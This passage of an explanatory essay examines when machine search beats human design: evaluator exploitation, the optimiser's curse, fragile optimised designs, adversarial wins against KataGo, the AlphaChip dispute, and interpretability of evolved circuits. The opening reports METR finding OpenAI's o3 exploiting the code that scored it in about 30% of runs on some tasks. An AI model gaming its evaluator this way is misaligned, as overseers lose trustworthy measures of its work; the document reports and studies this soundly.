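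These accounts show that exploitation happens in many kinds of search, but we can't infer from them how often it happens, because people remember and submit the strangest stories. Lehman and colleagues, whose collection inspired this one, chose 32 stories from 90 submissions. Rates seem to vary greatly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the evaluator in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on another set. In the first set, the model could see the code that scored it.

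### The best score is usually too good

A search can also mislead its users even when the evaluator has no loophole. Every score contains some error, and the highest-scoring candidate is likely to be one whose error raised its score. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse. They showed that even if every estimate is right on average, people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect the result to fall short of that estimate.

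The effect is easiest to see when there is nothing to find. Suppose that $n$ candidates are equally good, and that each score differs from the truth by a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score will then be too high by an average of

$$E_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

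where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one error is below $x$.

| Candidates scored | Average overestimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

For example, suppose every antenna in a search is really 80% efficient, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 100 will appear to be about 85% efficient, and the best of a million about 90%. The larger search's apparent improvement is entirely due to simulator error.

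Real candidates differ in quality, which makes things better. Let their true quality vary with standard deviation $\tau$ and the errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, both normally distributed. On average, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If quality and error vary equally, half of the winning design's lead over the average is real. The best of 100 candidates will score about 3.5 points above average but be only 1.8 points better. The best of a million will score about 6.9 points above average and be 3.4 points better. A longer search therefore finds a better design, even though it also exaggerates the score more. The optimiser's curse is a poor reason to stop searching, although it does justify distrusting the winning score. But if errors vary three times as much as quality does, only a tenth of the lead is real.

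These calculations assume that the errors are equally large for every candidate and unrelated to one another. Neither assumption holds for surrogate models, which tend to be least accurate for designs unlike their training examples and often make the same error on similar designs. A large search may therefore find a whole group of similar bad designs that the surrogate overrates, and their similarity can make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

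Designers can correct for luck by testing the winner again. The new error is unrelated to why the design won, so the new score is right on average. The error in a single repeat still has a standard deviation of 1, but averaging 25 independent repeats reduces that to 0.2. If the designers retest ten finalists and report the best new score, it will again tend to be too high, though by less. They should use one round of tests to choose the winner and a separate round to measure how good it is.

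The new test must also be able to make different errors from the first, because a simulator that gives the same answer every time will repeat its mistakes. A full simulation can correct a surrogate's errors, and prototype measurements can correct the simulator's. NASA's communications antenna was the only finalist to exceed its specification in simulation, which was a reason to suspect the result, but it held up well when the team retested it in these ways.

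Researchers can also introduce selection error when they report results. Sakana's original median speed-up of 1.52 covered only the 186 tasks on which its kernels did at least as well as PyTorch. Lange and colleagues give a median of 1.34 across all 250 tasks. If every kernel had been exactly as fast as PyTorch, and timing errors had a standard deviation of 10%, about half the kernels would still have counted as successes by luck, with a median speed-up of about 7%.

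### Strong where tested, weak elsewhere

A design can score well without exploiting a flaw in the test, repeat that score when retested, and still break easily. One explanation is highly optimised tolerance, which the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed in 1999. They argued that optimising a system with limited resources to withstand expected disturbances tends to leave it very sensitive to unexpected ones and to small flaws in how it is built.

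Their best-known example is a forest with firebreaks, which a simplified version can illustrate. Suppose a forest has a western half and an eastern half, each a row of 900 trees. The owner can afford to divide the forest into 20 blocks in total, and each fire burns one block. If 90% of lightning strikes the west, the owner should make the western blocks smaller. With $a$ blocks in the west and $b$ in the east, the average loss per fire is

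$$L=0.9\times\frac{900}{a}+0.1\times\frac{900}{b},\qquad a+b=20$$

This is smallest when $a/b=\sqrt{0.9/0.1}=3$, which gives 15 blocks of 60 trees in the west and 5 blocks of 180 trees in the east. The average loss is then 72 trees, 20% less than the 90 lost with equal blocks. But if the storms shift and 90% of lightning strikes the east, the optimised forest loses an average of 168 trees, 87% more than the forest with equal blocks, which still loses 90.

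The owner of a searched design can make it robust to a shift in conditions by including that shift in the objective, though the design will often perform somewhat worse in ordinary conditions. The search doesn't select for robustness to disturbances the objective leaves out. A search for the lightest bracket that holds 100 kilograms will tend to find one that breaks at just over 100, because any spare strength would add weight without improving the score.

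The successful oscillators from Layzell's experiment depended on the particular parts and room they evolved with, because the search never tested them with any others. When the researchers swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope Layzell was using to observe them. An earlier circuit evolved by Adrian Thompson was sensitive to temperature. Bird and Layzell had trouble explaining how the oscillators worked, and a simulation that included the stray electrical effects they expected didn't oscillate.

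A search that maximises the average result can use up a safety margin, because it will risk an occasional bad loss for a better average. Meta's program Diplodocus plays a silent version of Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War. As Germany, it concentrated on building fleets, which left its border with France weakly defended. This worked very well, mainly because most French players didn't see a Germany full of ships as a threat and left it alone. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that copying the opening would probably improve his average result, but he doesn't play it in full because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

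### Superhuman Go programs and the amateur

The clearest example of a hidden weakness comes from Go, in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Go programs have been stronger than any human for years, and professionals have learned new ideas from them, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, learned mainly by playing an enormous number of games against itself.

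In a 2023 paper, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. The attacker didn't play Go well in any ordinary sense. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, though most human players would have noticed the danger.

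People could also copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. The same strategy worked on other leading programs. A likely reason is that programs that learn from their own games rarely encounter such rings, since no good player would try to build one.

KataGo does win at Go, and it has won far too many games for its strength to be a fluke, so neither evaluator exploitation nor luck can explain this weakness. Its opponents in those games were trying to play well, and the results gave almost no evidence of how it would do against an opponent who was looking for a mistake.

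The problem has proved hard to repair. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeatedly training new attackers and retraining KataGo against them | 81% |
| Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the attacks they were trained against, but new attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring. The new type of network lost too, which suggests that the weakness doesn't come from one quirk of how KataGo's network is built. No one appears to have published a Go program since then that withstands a newly trained attacker, so the problem is probably still open.

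Go should be an easy place to fix a weakness like this. The rules are simple and fixed, games are quick to play, and the researchers knew exactly what kind of mistake they were trying to prevent. A team with a radio chip or power controller designed by search would usually know less about where to look. But few devices have an opponent, so a radio chip might have a similarly strange weakness and never encounter the conditions that trigger it, unless someone tried to make it fail.

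### Which of these failures do human designs share?

People also exploit evaluators. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. A search might produce a program that does the same thing, but people wrote this one deliberately, and some people at Volkswagen knew the results were false. A search may exploit an evaluator without anyone knowing, which can make the fault harder to find.

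A search can also violate requirements that engineers know but don't write down. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a neural network learned to control the hot plasma in a fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using magnetic coils that weren't meant for that purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the team never to do it again. A human engineer would have known not to use those coils, but the objective didn't include mechanical strain. The processor cores that scored well without performance counters are a milder example. In both cases, the fix was obvious once an expert had seen the result. The fusion team retrained the controller without the extra coils.

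The optimiser's curse affects anyone who picks the best of several options, and Smith and Winkler were writing about managers choosing between projects. But people usually compare far fewer options than a machine search does. With the errors assumed above, someone who tries 16 equally good designs will overestimate the best by about 1.8 on average, compared with 4.9 for a search through a million. An engineer who knows why a design should work also has some evidence that doesn't come from its score.

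Hidden weaknesses are common in human designs too. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which opened in Washington State in July 1940, was unusually slender because its designers had chosen a shallow deck over a deeper, more expensive one. They had allowed for the steady push of the wind, but not for how it could make such a light, flexible deck twist. The bridge collapsed four months later in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour. Like the owner of the forest, the designers had saved resources where the expected conditions allowed it.

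Engineers studied the collapse, worked out what had happened, and began testing models of long bridges in wind tunnels. They could apply the lesson widely because long suspension bridges resemble one another. Templates therefore have an advantage that a single design's score doesn't include, because later designers can learn from the past failures of a familiar type of device. The makers of a radio chip with a layout unlike any other have much less history to draw on, so they have to discover more of its weaknesses themselves.

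## When does learned search fail to beat people or simpler methods?

Learned search tends to fail when its evaluator predicts real performance poorly, when it can't run enough trials, or when a simpler method already does well. These failures are easy to miss because a new method can look impressive next to a weak baseline. The longest public argument about such a failure concerns AlphaChip, a Google system for arranging the parts of a chip. Google says AlphaChip outperforms human experts, but outside researchers have found that it usually performs worse than a 1983 technique called simulated annealing.

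### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no search method beats the others when we average over every possible problem. For example, suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, each either good or bad, which gives eight possible problems. One method tests A and then B. Another tests A, then tests B if A was good and C if A was bad. Each method finds a good design within two tests in six of the eight problems. So does any other method that doesn't repeat a test, because the result for one design doesn't help predict the others when all eight problems count equally.

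In general, let $f$ be a problem, meaning a function that gives every design a score, and let $d_m$ be the list of scores a method has seen after $m$ tests. For any two methods $a$ and $b$,

$$\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a)=\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,b)$$

The proof of the no-free-lunch theorems assumes that the number of designs is finite and that no method tests the same design twice. *Social Algorithms* (2018) points out that nearly all methods for continuous problems break the second condition. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorems fail for functions of real numbers, and so for designs that can vary continuously, except in a few extreme cases.

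The most important assumption is that every possible problem has equal weight, which matters because nearly all of them have no pattern for a search to use. If each of the 1.1 trillion versions of the board with forty spots for metal either works or fails, a list of which ones work would fill about 137 gigabytes. For nearly all possible problems, no description is much shorter, so a simulator that fits in one gigabyte can represent only a vanishingly small share of them. The problems engineers care about are in that share, because they come from physical laws that fit on a page, and similar designs usually behave similarly. A search that uses these patterns can easily beat one that doesn't.

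Search can therefore still be useful under these theorems, but a method's advantage has to come from what *Computational reach of machine learning models is independent of untrained quantum resources* (2023) calls a "matching" between the problem and the resources used on it. A method that wins on one set of problems may lose on another, so its makers need to test it on the kind of problem they say it can solve.

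### Google's claim about chip layout

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block can contain hundreds of large components called macros, mostly memories, and millions of tiny standard cells. Macro positions affect wire length, and so the chip's speed and power use. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that engineers spend months on these layouts and wait up to 72 hours for software to evaluate each attempt.

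Their system, which Google later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning to place one macro at a time on a grid. Other software then roughly places the standard cells, and the system receives a reward:

$$R=-\text{wirelength}-0.01\times\text{congestion}-0.01\times\text{density}$$

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The quantity being minimised is called the proxy cost because it stands in for a full evaluation, which would be far too slow to run after every attempt.

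The researchers first trained the system on 20 blocks for 48 hours, a stage called pre-training. It then spent up to 6 hours on each new block, using 16 graphics processors. The researchers compared its layouts for five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU, with manual layouts and with those from RePlAce, a leading academic program. They described the results as "superior or comparable" to human layouts on all key measures.

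On all five blocks, the most delayed signal missed its deadline by less in the system's layout than in either rival's. Its other results were mixed. Compared with the manual layouts, its wires were shorter on three blocks and longer on two. The total delay across all late signals was worse on three blocks. Five blocks is a small sample, and outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison because the blocks belonged to Google.

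### The challenge from simpler methods

Simulated annealing starts with any layout and tries random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps a change that raises the cost by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks during the search. A change that raises the cost by 0.005 has a 37% chance of being kept when $T$ is 0.005, but less than a 1% chance once $T$ has fallen to 0.001. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape layouts that no single change can improve.

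The 2021 paper reported that its system also beat simulated annealing. In 2022, other researchers at Google claimed in an unpublished paper, *Stronger Baselines*, that a better version of annealing beat the new system. Google declined to publish it. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), an internal committee decided that the experiments in *Stronger Baselines* didn't support its conclusions.

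Cheng, Kahng and colleagues ran a major outside test of Google's macro placement method in 2023 and greatly expanded it in 2025 (*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023). In the first round, they compared the method with annealing, RePlAce, human experts and a commercial program from Cadence. They concluded that annealing and the human experts were better, although they hadn't pre-trained Google's system.

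In *The False Dawn* (2023), chip researcher Igor Markov combined the evidence from both groups and concluded that Google's method was worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. He also argued that errors undermined the integrity of the original paper, and added that no reinforcement learning method had reached the top five in an open contest in 2023. A later version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, appeared in a leading computing magazine in November 2024.

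*Nature*, which had published the original paper, announced an investigation in September 2023. That month it also retracted Kahng's accompanying commentary, because new information about the methods had changed his assessment. A year later, the journal removed its warning and published an addendum with more detail about the method. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as finding "little that actually needs correcting".

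The journal considered the paper vindicated by the review, but the review didn't give outsiders a way to test the main claim. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that people "cannot say the claims are wrong", but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks.

### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues object that Cheng's first test wasn't a fair trial of their method, mainly because it left out pre-training. They compare this to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game. In one of their own tests, on the open-source processor Ariane, a system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in 6.

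They also complain that the test used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and 26 programs generating practice layouts instead of 512. They say that training stopped too early on at least four of the six test cases, and that the test chips used older manufacturing processes, on which congestion behaves differently.

The reply also describes a blind comparison that Google ran in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. Each block's engineer ranked its layouts without knowing who or what had made them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. This is good evidence if the reply describes it accurately, but Google hasn't released the layouts. Goldie and colleagues say the software companies' licences forbid public comparisons.

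Google has also used AlphaChip in real products. The reply lists 10 layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium (a later TPU), and 7 in Google's Axion processors. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips. Markov suggested that Google might have used inferior layouts to support its research, but this seems unlikely for a product as valuable as the TPU. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating experts on the usual measures.

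Production use shows that AlphaChip's layouts were good enough for expensive chips, but not that they were better than what annealing would have produced with similar effort. Google's published chart compares AlphaChip's wire lengths only with those of the company's own design team.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute, so the measurements that others can repeat deserve the most weight. Kahng helped create RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov was an author of *Stronger Baselines*, which he didn't disclose in his critique, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. In 2026, the magazine's publisher attached an expression of concern to his article while it investigates. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a chip design company, Ricursive Intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* promotes the company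 partly by citing AlphaChip.

### The second round of tests

Cheng and colleagues designed their 2025 tests to answer most of Google's objections. They used the pre-trained model Google released in August 2024, added designs for 7-nanometre processes, and trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggested. They also improved their version of annealing to run 80 searches in parallel and periodically restart the worst ones from copies of the best.

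| Test | Baselines | Computing for AlphaChip | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2021 | Manual layouts, RePlAce, annealing | 16 graphics processors for up to 6 hours | 20 blocks, 48 hours |
| Cheng and colleagues, first round | Human experts, RePlAce, annealing, Cadence | 8 graphics processors, 26 practice programs | None |
| Cheng and colleagues, second round | The same, with stronger annealing | 8 graphics processors, 256 practice programs, for 36 hours or more | Google's released model, plus some of their own |

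The main comparison covered three processor designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing achieved the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and a version of AlphaChip did in the other three. Cadence's program produced the shortest wires in eight cases. AlphaChip had less total signal delay than annealing in more than half the cases, but human experts generally beat it on the final measures for the two larger designs.

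AlphaChip was also much more expensive to run. It took 64 hours to produce one layout, compared with 11 hours for annealing. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues give, that is about $2,100 for AlphaChip, excluding pre-training, and $36 for annealing. Cadence's program needed only 20 minutes on eight processor threads, though it requires a paid licence.

To check that they were running AlphaChip properly, Cheng and colleagues tested it on the one block Google has made public, a version of Ariane. Their pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761 (lower is better), beating the 0.787 Google had published, but annealing reached 0.750. They then built a block four times as large, on which AlphaChip failed to learn without pre-training. Pre-training clearly helped, as Google had said it would, and the pre-trained version succeeded after 189 hours, but annealing got a slightly better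 result in 10 hours.

Goldie and colleagues had also called it unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software released years after their work, so Cheng and colleagues tried the 2019 version of Cadence's software on the 7-nanometre Ariane design. It still produced wires about 13% shorter than AlphaChip's.

Cheng and colleagues' set-up still differed from Google's. They used 256 practice programs instead of 512, though they cite Google's work to argue that this affects only speed. They also tested on general-purpose processors, while the released model had been trained on TPU blocks. At Google, AlphaChip trains on blocks from earlier TPUs and then lays out similar blocks for a new one, and the no-free-lunch theorems suggest that experience should help most in such cases. AlphaChip could therefore be useful at Google but a poor choice for most other chipmakers.

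On public designs, the evidence favours annealing and commercial software over AlphaChip. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the original claims. Google could settle much of the dispute by releasing a few old TPU blocks with the layouts AlphaChip made for them.

### When random search is enough

Neural architecture search looks for a good arrangement of a neural network's layers and connections. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared leading methods with random search on two standard tests, one using English text and the other small images. Their random search trained randomly chosen networks and stopped training the unpromising ones early. It did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on both tests.

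The second version trained one large network containing all the candidates, then used the shared weights to score each one. It still chose candidates at random, but it got the best result of any architecture search on the text test and nearly the best on the image test.

Random search does well when good designs are common. If 1% of designs are nearly as good as the best, 300 random attempts have a 95% chance of including one. If only one design in a million is that good, reaching the same chance takes about 3 million attempts. Researchers built their design spaces from components that already worked well, so the people who chose the space deserved much of the credit for a good network.

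Later results were more mixed. In 2020, Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci compared eight search methods on five datasets and found that many barely beat the average randomly chosen network. How the networks were trained often mattered more than their architecture. For NAS-Bench-101, a 2019 benchmark, researchers trained about 423,000 small networks so that others could compare search methods with little computation. But on that benchmark, evolutionary search beat random search when it had enough trials. Cleverer search can help, but its developers need to show how much it improves on random choices from the same set of designs.

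### Learned rules for training

An optimiser is a rule for adjusting a neural network's weights during training. The simplest changes each weight $w$ to $w-\eta g$, where $g$ is the slope of the error and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a step size that somebody has to choose. Adam, a popular hand-designed optimiser, also adapts the step for each weight. VeLO, released by Google researchers in 2022, uses a trained neural network to decide the steps. Training it took about 4,000 TPU-months, and its makers hoped to spare users from choosing any settings.

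*VeLO* (2022) reports that its learned optimiser was on average more than seven times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. But the optimiser did badly on a handful of problems, and on average it didn't beat optimisers whose settings people had tuned over thousands of trials.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) describes a less favourable independent test of VeLO, a learned optimiser. Users have to specify the number of training steps in advance, and VeLO's results often depended heavily on that number. It wasn't consistently faster or more accurate than hand-made optimisers, even though the testers hadn't tuned those. VeLO may have looked much better in its makers' evaluation because they tested it mainly on tasks that resembled its training tasks.

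In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* a more convincing success for learned training rules. Their system discovered a reinforcement learning rule by having many agents play a large set of games and adjusting the rule they learned by. The resulting rule beat all existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games. It also outperformed several leading methods on benchmarks that weren't used in the search, the kind of test on which VeLO had performed poorly. This is strong evidence that learned search can improve on decades of expert work, though the comparison comes from the rule's own developers. Games also suit search well, since they give exact scores and an agent can play millions of them.

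### The conditions for search to win

Search needs an evaluator that takes little compute and reliably gives better designs better scores. AlphaChip's proxy cost takes little compute, but it may not track design quality very well. Cheng and colleagues fully evaluated 30 good AlphaChip layouts of the same design. In a random pair of these, the layout with the lower proxy cost would have shorter wires about 70% of the time, but less total signal delay only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

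If the proxy and the true quality are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the best of a million random candidates by proxy will have a true quality about $4.9\rho$ standard deviations above average (the same 4.9 as in the optimiser's curse). The 55% figure corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.14, so searching a million layouts would improve total delay by only about 0.7 standard deviations, less than the 0.85 from fully evaluating three random layouts and keeping the best. For wire length, the correlation is roughly 0.59, and the same search gains about 2.9, as much as fully evaluating 300 layouts. At 72 hours each, those evaluations would take one machine about two and a half years.

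A proxy that is quick to compute can therefore be excellent for one goal and nearly useless for another. These figures are rough because they come from only 30 layouts, and the correlation would probably look stronger if the sample included bad layouts. Goldie and colleagues reply that weak proxies are normal in machine learning, since language models learn from the very noisy signal of next-word prediction. But the error in a layout's proxy cost doesn't average out the way that noise does over trillions of words.

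The number of trials matters just as much. If every candidate needed the full 72-hour evaluation, one machine could try only about 120 layouts a year. Matrix multiplication and antenna design suited search much better because their evaluators were quick and accurate.

Learned search also needs an objective that people can state precisely. "Use fewer multiplications" is precise, but "make a good chip" could mean many things. On one TPU block in the 2021 paper, AlphaChip's layout used 12% less power than the manual one, but its total signal delay was 73% greater. That might suit a battery-powered device, while a chip that has to run at a fixed speed would need more work to fix the late signals. The search can't choose between such layouts unless someone has specified how much extra delay is acceptable for each watt saved.

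Even when all these conditions hold, a learned search can still fail to beat a simpler one. AlphaChip and annealing could minimise the same proxy cost, so AlphaChip had to find better layouts to justify its extra computing, and on most of the public designs it didn't.

### What people still supply

Even in the chip projects of 2026, search handles only part of the job. People set the overall design of Jalapeño and supplied many of ArchAgent's ideas. AlphaChip also handles only part of the design. It decides where to put macros in a block, after people have chosen what the chip should do, which blocks it needs and how they connect.

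People also adjust the objective when circumstances change. Google's engineers advised Cheng and colleagues to halve the default weight on density, and Goldie and colleagues say that older manufacturing processes may need different weights. Choosing those weights requires knowing which problems will be hard to fix later. If a layout is too crowded to wire, for example, engineers can spread out its components, ask for a larger block, or ask the people who wrote the circuit description to simplify it.

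An automated search could include some of these options, but each would enlarge the design space and slow the evaluation. To compare two chip architectures fairly, a team may need to produce a reasonable layout for each, write software for it, and estimate which programs customers will want to run in three years. That estimate cannot be tested reliably in a simulator, so the choice of architecture still depends heavily on human judgement.

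## Can people work out why a searched design works?

People can often explain part of why a searched design works, but the explanation may take much longer than the search did. Two researchers who studied a tiny circuit from 1996 worked out most of what it did but never found the main physical effect it relied on. Go players, chess grandmasters and physicists have had more success, taking ideas from machine-found solutions that they could use elsewhere. Engineers can avoid much of this work by searching only among designs that people can read.

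### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted to see what evolution could do with a real chip without the usual rules of circuit design. He used a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) describes the task as telling a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

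This would be easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson's circuit had no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Very fast parts therefore had to measure a very slow signal, and many people thought this couldn't work.

The search used a 100-cell corner of the chip. The cells' settings took up 1,800 bits, which allows about $10^{542}$ different circuits. A computer loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of sound, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates each and took two to three weeks. From about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson was working on another project and spent no time on the search while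 it ran.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path that led to the output, which eliminated about half the cells and wires. Next, a program fixed cells at a constant value, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these unconnected cells constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

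The circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range of temperatures that occurred during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. Moving the circuit to a different part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, but another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

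### What the later analysis explained

Thompson went on to study the circuit with Paul Layzell, who had evolved the oscillators and the accidental radio. They published *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* in 1999. Engineers normally explain a device by saying what each part does, but an evolved circuit may not have parts with separate jobs. Thompson and Layzell therefore used methods closer to those of neuroscience, such as disabling pieces of the circuit and recording its behavior under abnormal conditions.

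They found that the circuit's three sections all settle into a fixed state while the input voltage is high, the first two within 20 nanoseconds. The output changes only after the input falls, in the next 200 nanoseconds. Each high pulse lasts 0.5 milliseconds for the slower tone and 0.05 milliseconds for the faster one. The circuit therefore responds to the length of a pulse even though nothing seems to happen in it during the pulse.

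The researchers found this hard to believe, so they monitored the chip's power consumption, tapped its internal signals, and built a detector for pulses too short to see otherwise. None of these revealed any activity. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced its behaviour.

Thompson and Layzell learned more from the evolutionary record. They examined the circuit's first ancestor that had responded to the tones. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. The first section of the final circuit does something similar, and the other two sections turn the difference into a steady output. The researchers could reproduce this second stage in simulation. This account also explains the unconnected cells, which lie beside or on the paths between the sections and slightly change the timing of the signals.

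But they never discovered how the first section retains the length of the pulse. Their best guess was that an electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip.

Thompson and Layzell did not finish explaining the circuit, but their analysis showed that it was very unlikely to change its behaviour suddenly after months of running properly. Every high pulse resets the whole circuit to the same state, so small disturbances cannot build up. No search could rule out such a change by testing, because the tests would take too long.

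The circuit is an extreme case. Nothing in the search favoured designs that people could follow, and the candidates ran on a physical chip, so they could use effects that no simulation included. Still, two specialists couldn't fully explain the circuit, even though it had only 32 working cells.

### What Go players learned

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at Go. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, AlphaGo developer David Silver recalls that players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated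 a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

Professional Go players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared, according to a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues of more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good play.

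Players seem to have learned less from watching AlphaGo's moves than from having a program they could use to analyse their own positions. *Computers and chess masters* describes research in which the quality of moves stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program of the new kind became available. AlphaGo's match against Lee had been public for almost a year by then. Quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year and by about two points in less than two years, then levelled off. Younger players gained the most. Korean players doing military service, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly.

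It is harder to tell how much of this is understanding. Human moves have matched those of strong programs much more often since 2017, but copying could explain that. New moves don't prove understanding either, because a move copied from a program counts as new if no person has played it before. But opponents soon depart from memorised sequences, and then a professional has to know what the moves were for.

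People can also learn to play better Go from a program without learning how it chooses its moves. Professionals had been studying these programs for years before researchers trained another program to attack them and found that they misjudged groups of stones that encircle other stones.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. To choose a move, its neural network first converts each position into long lists of numbers. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from these numbers, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

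They represent a concept as a list of weights, $v$. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's numbers $t$ moves into the continuation it prefers, and $z_t^-$ the numbers at the same point in one it rejects. The researchers solve

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in the rejected one at every step up to $T$. In practice it needs a margin, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would satisfy it. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, tends to make most of the weights exactly zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the network's numbers.

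Most lists of weights found this way might mean nothing to a chess player, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a concept only if another AI system got better at playing similar positions after training on examples of it, and if it contained information more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They then turned positions that illustrated the remaining concepts into puzzles.

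In one puzzle, White has a queen and two rooks aimed at a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This gives Black time to prepare, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The preprint of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their individual scores:

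| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles. If these were split evenly across the three stages, the four players improved by five, three, two and one puzzles, which raised the group's score from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. That is a large improvement for people who were already among the best in the world.

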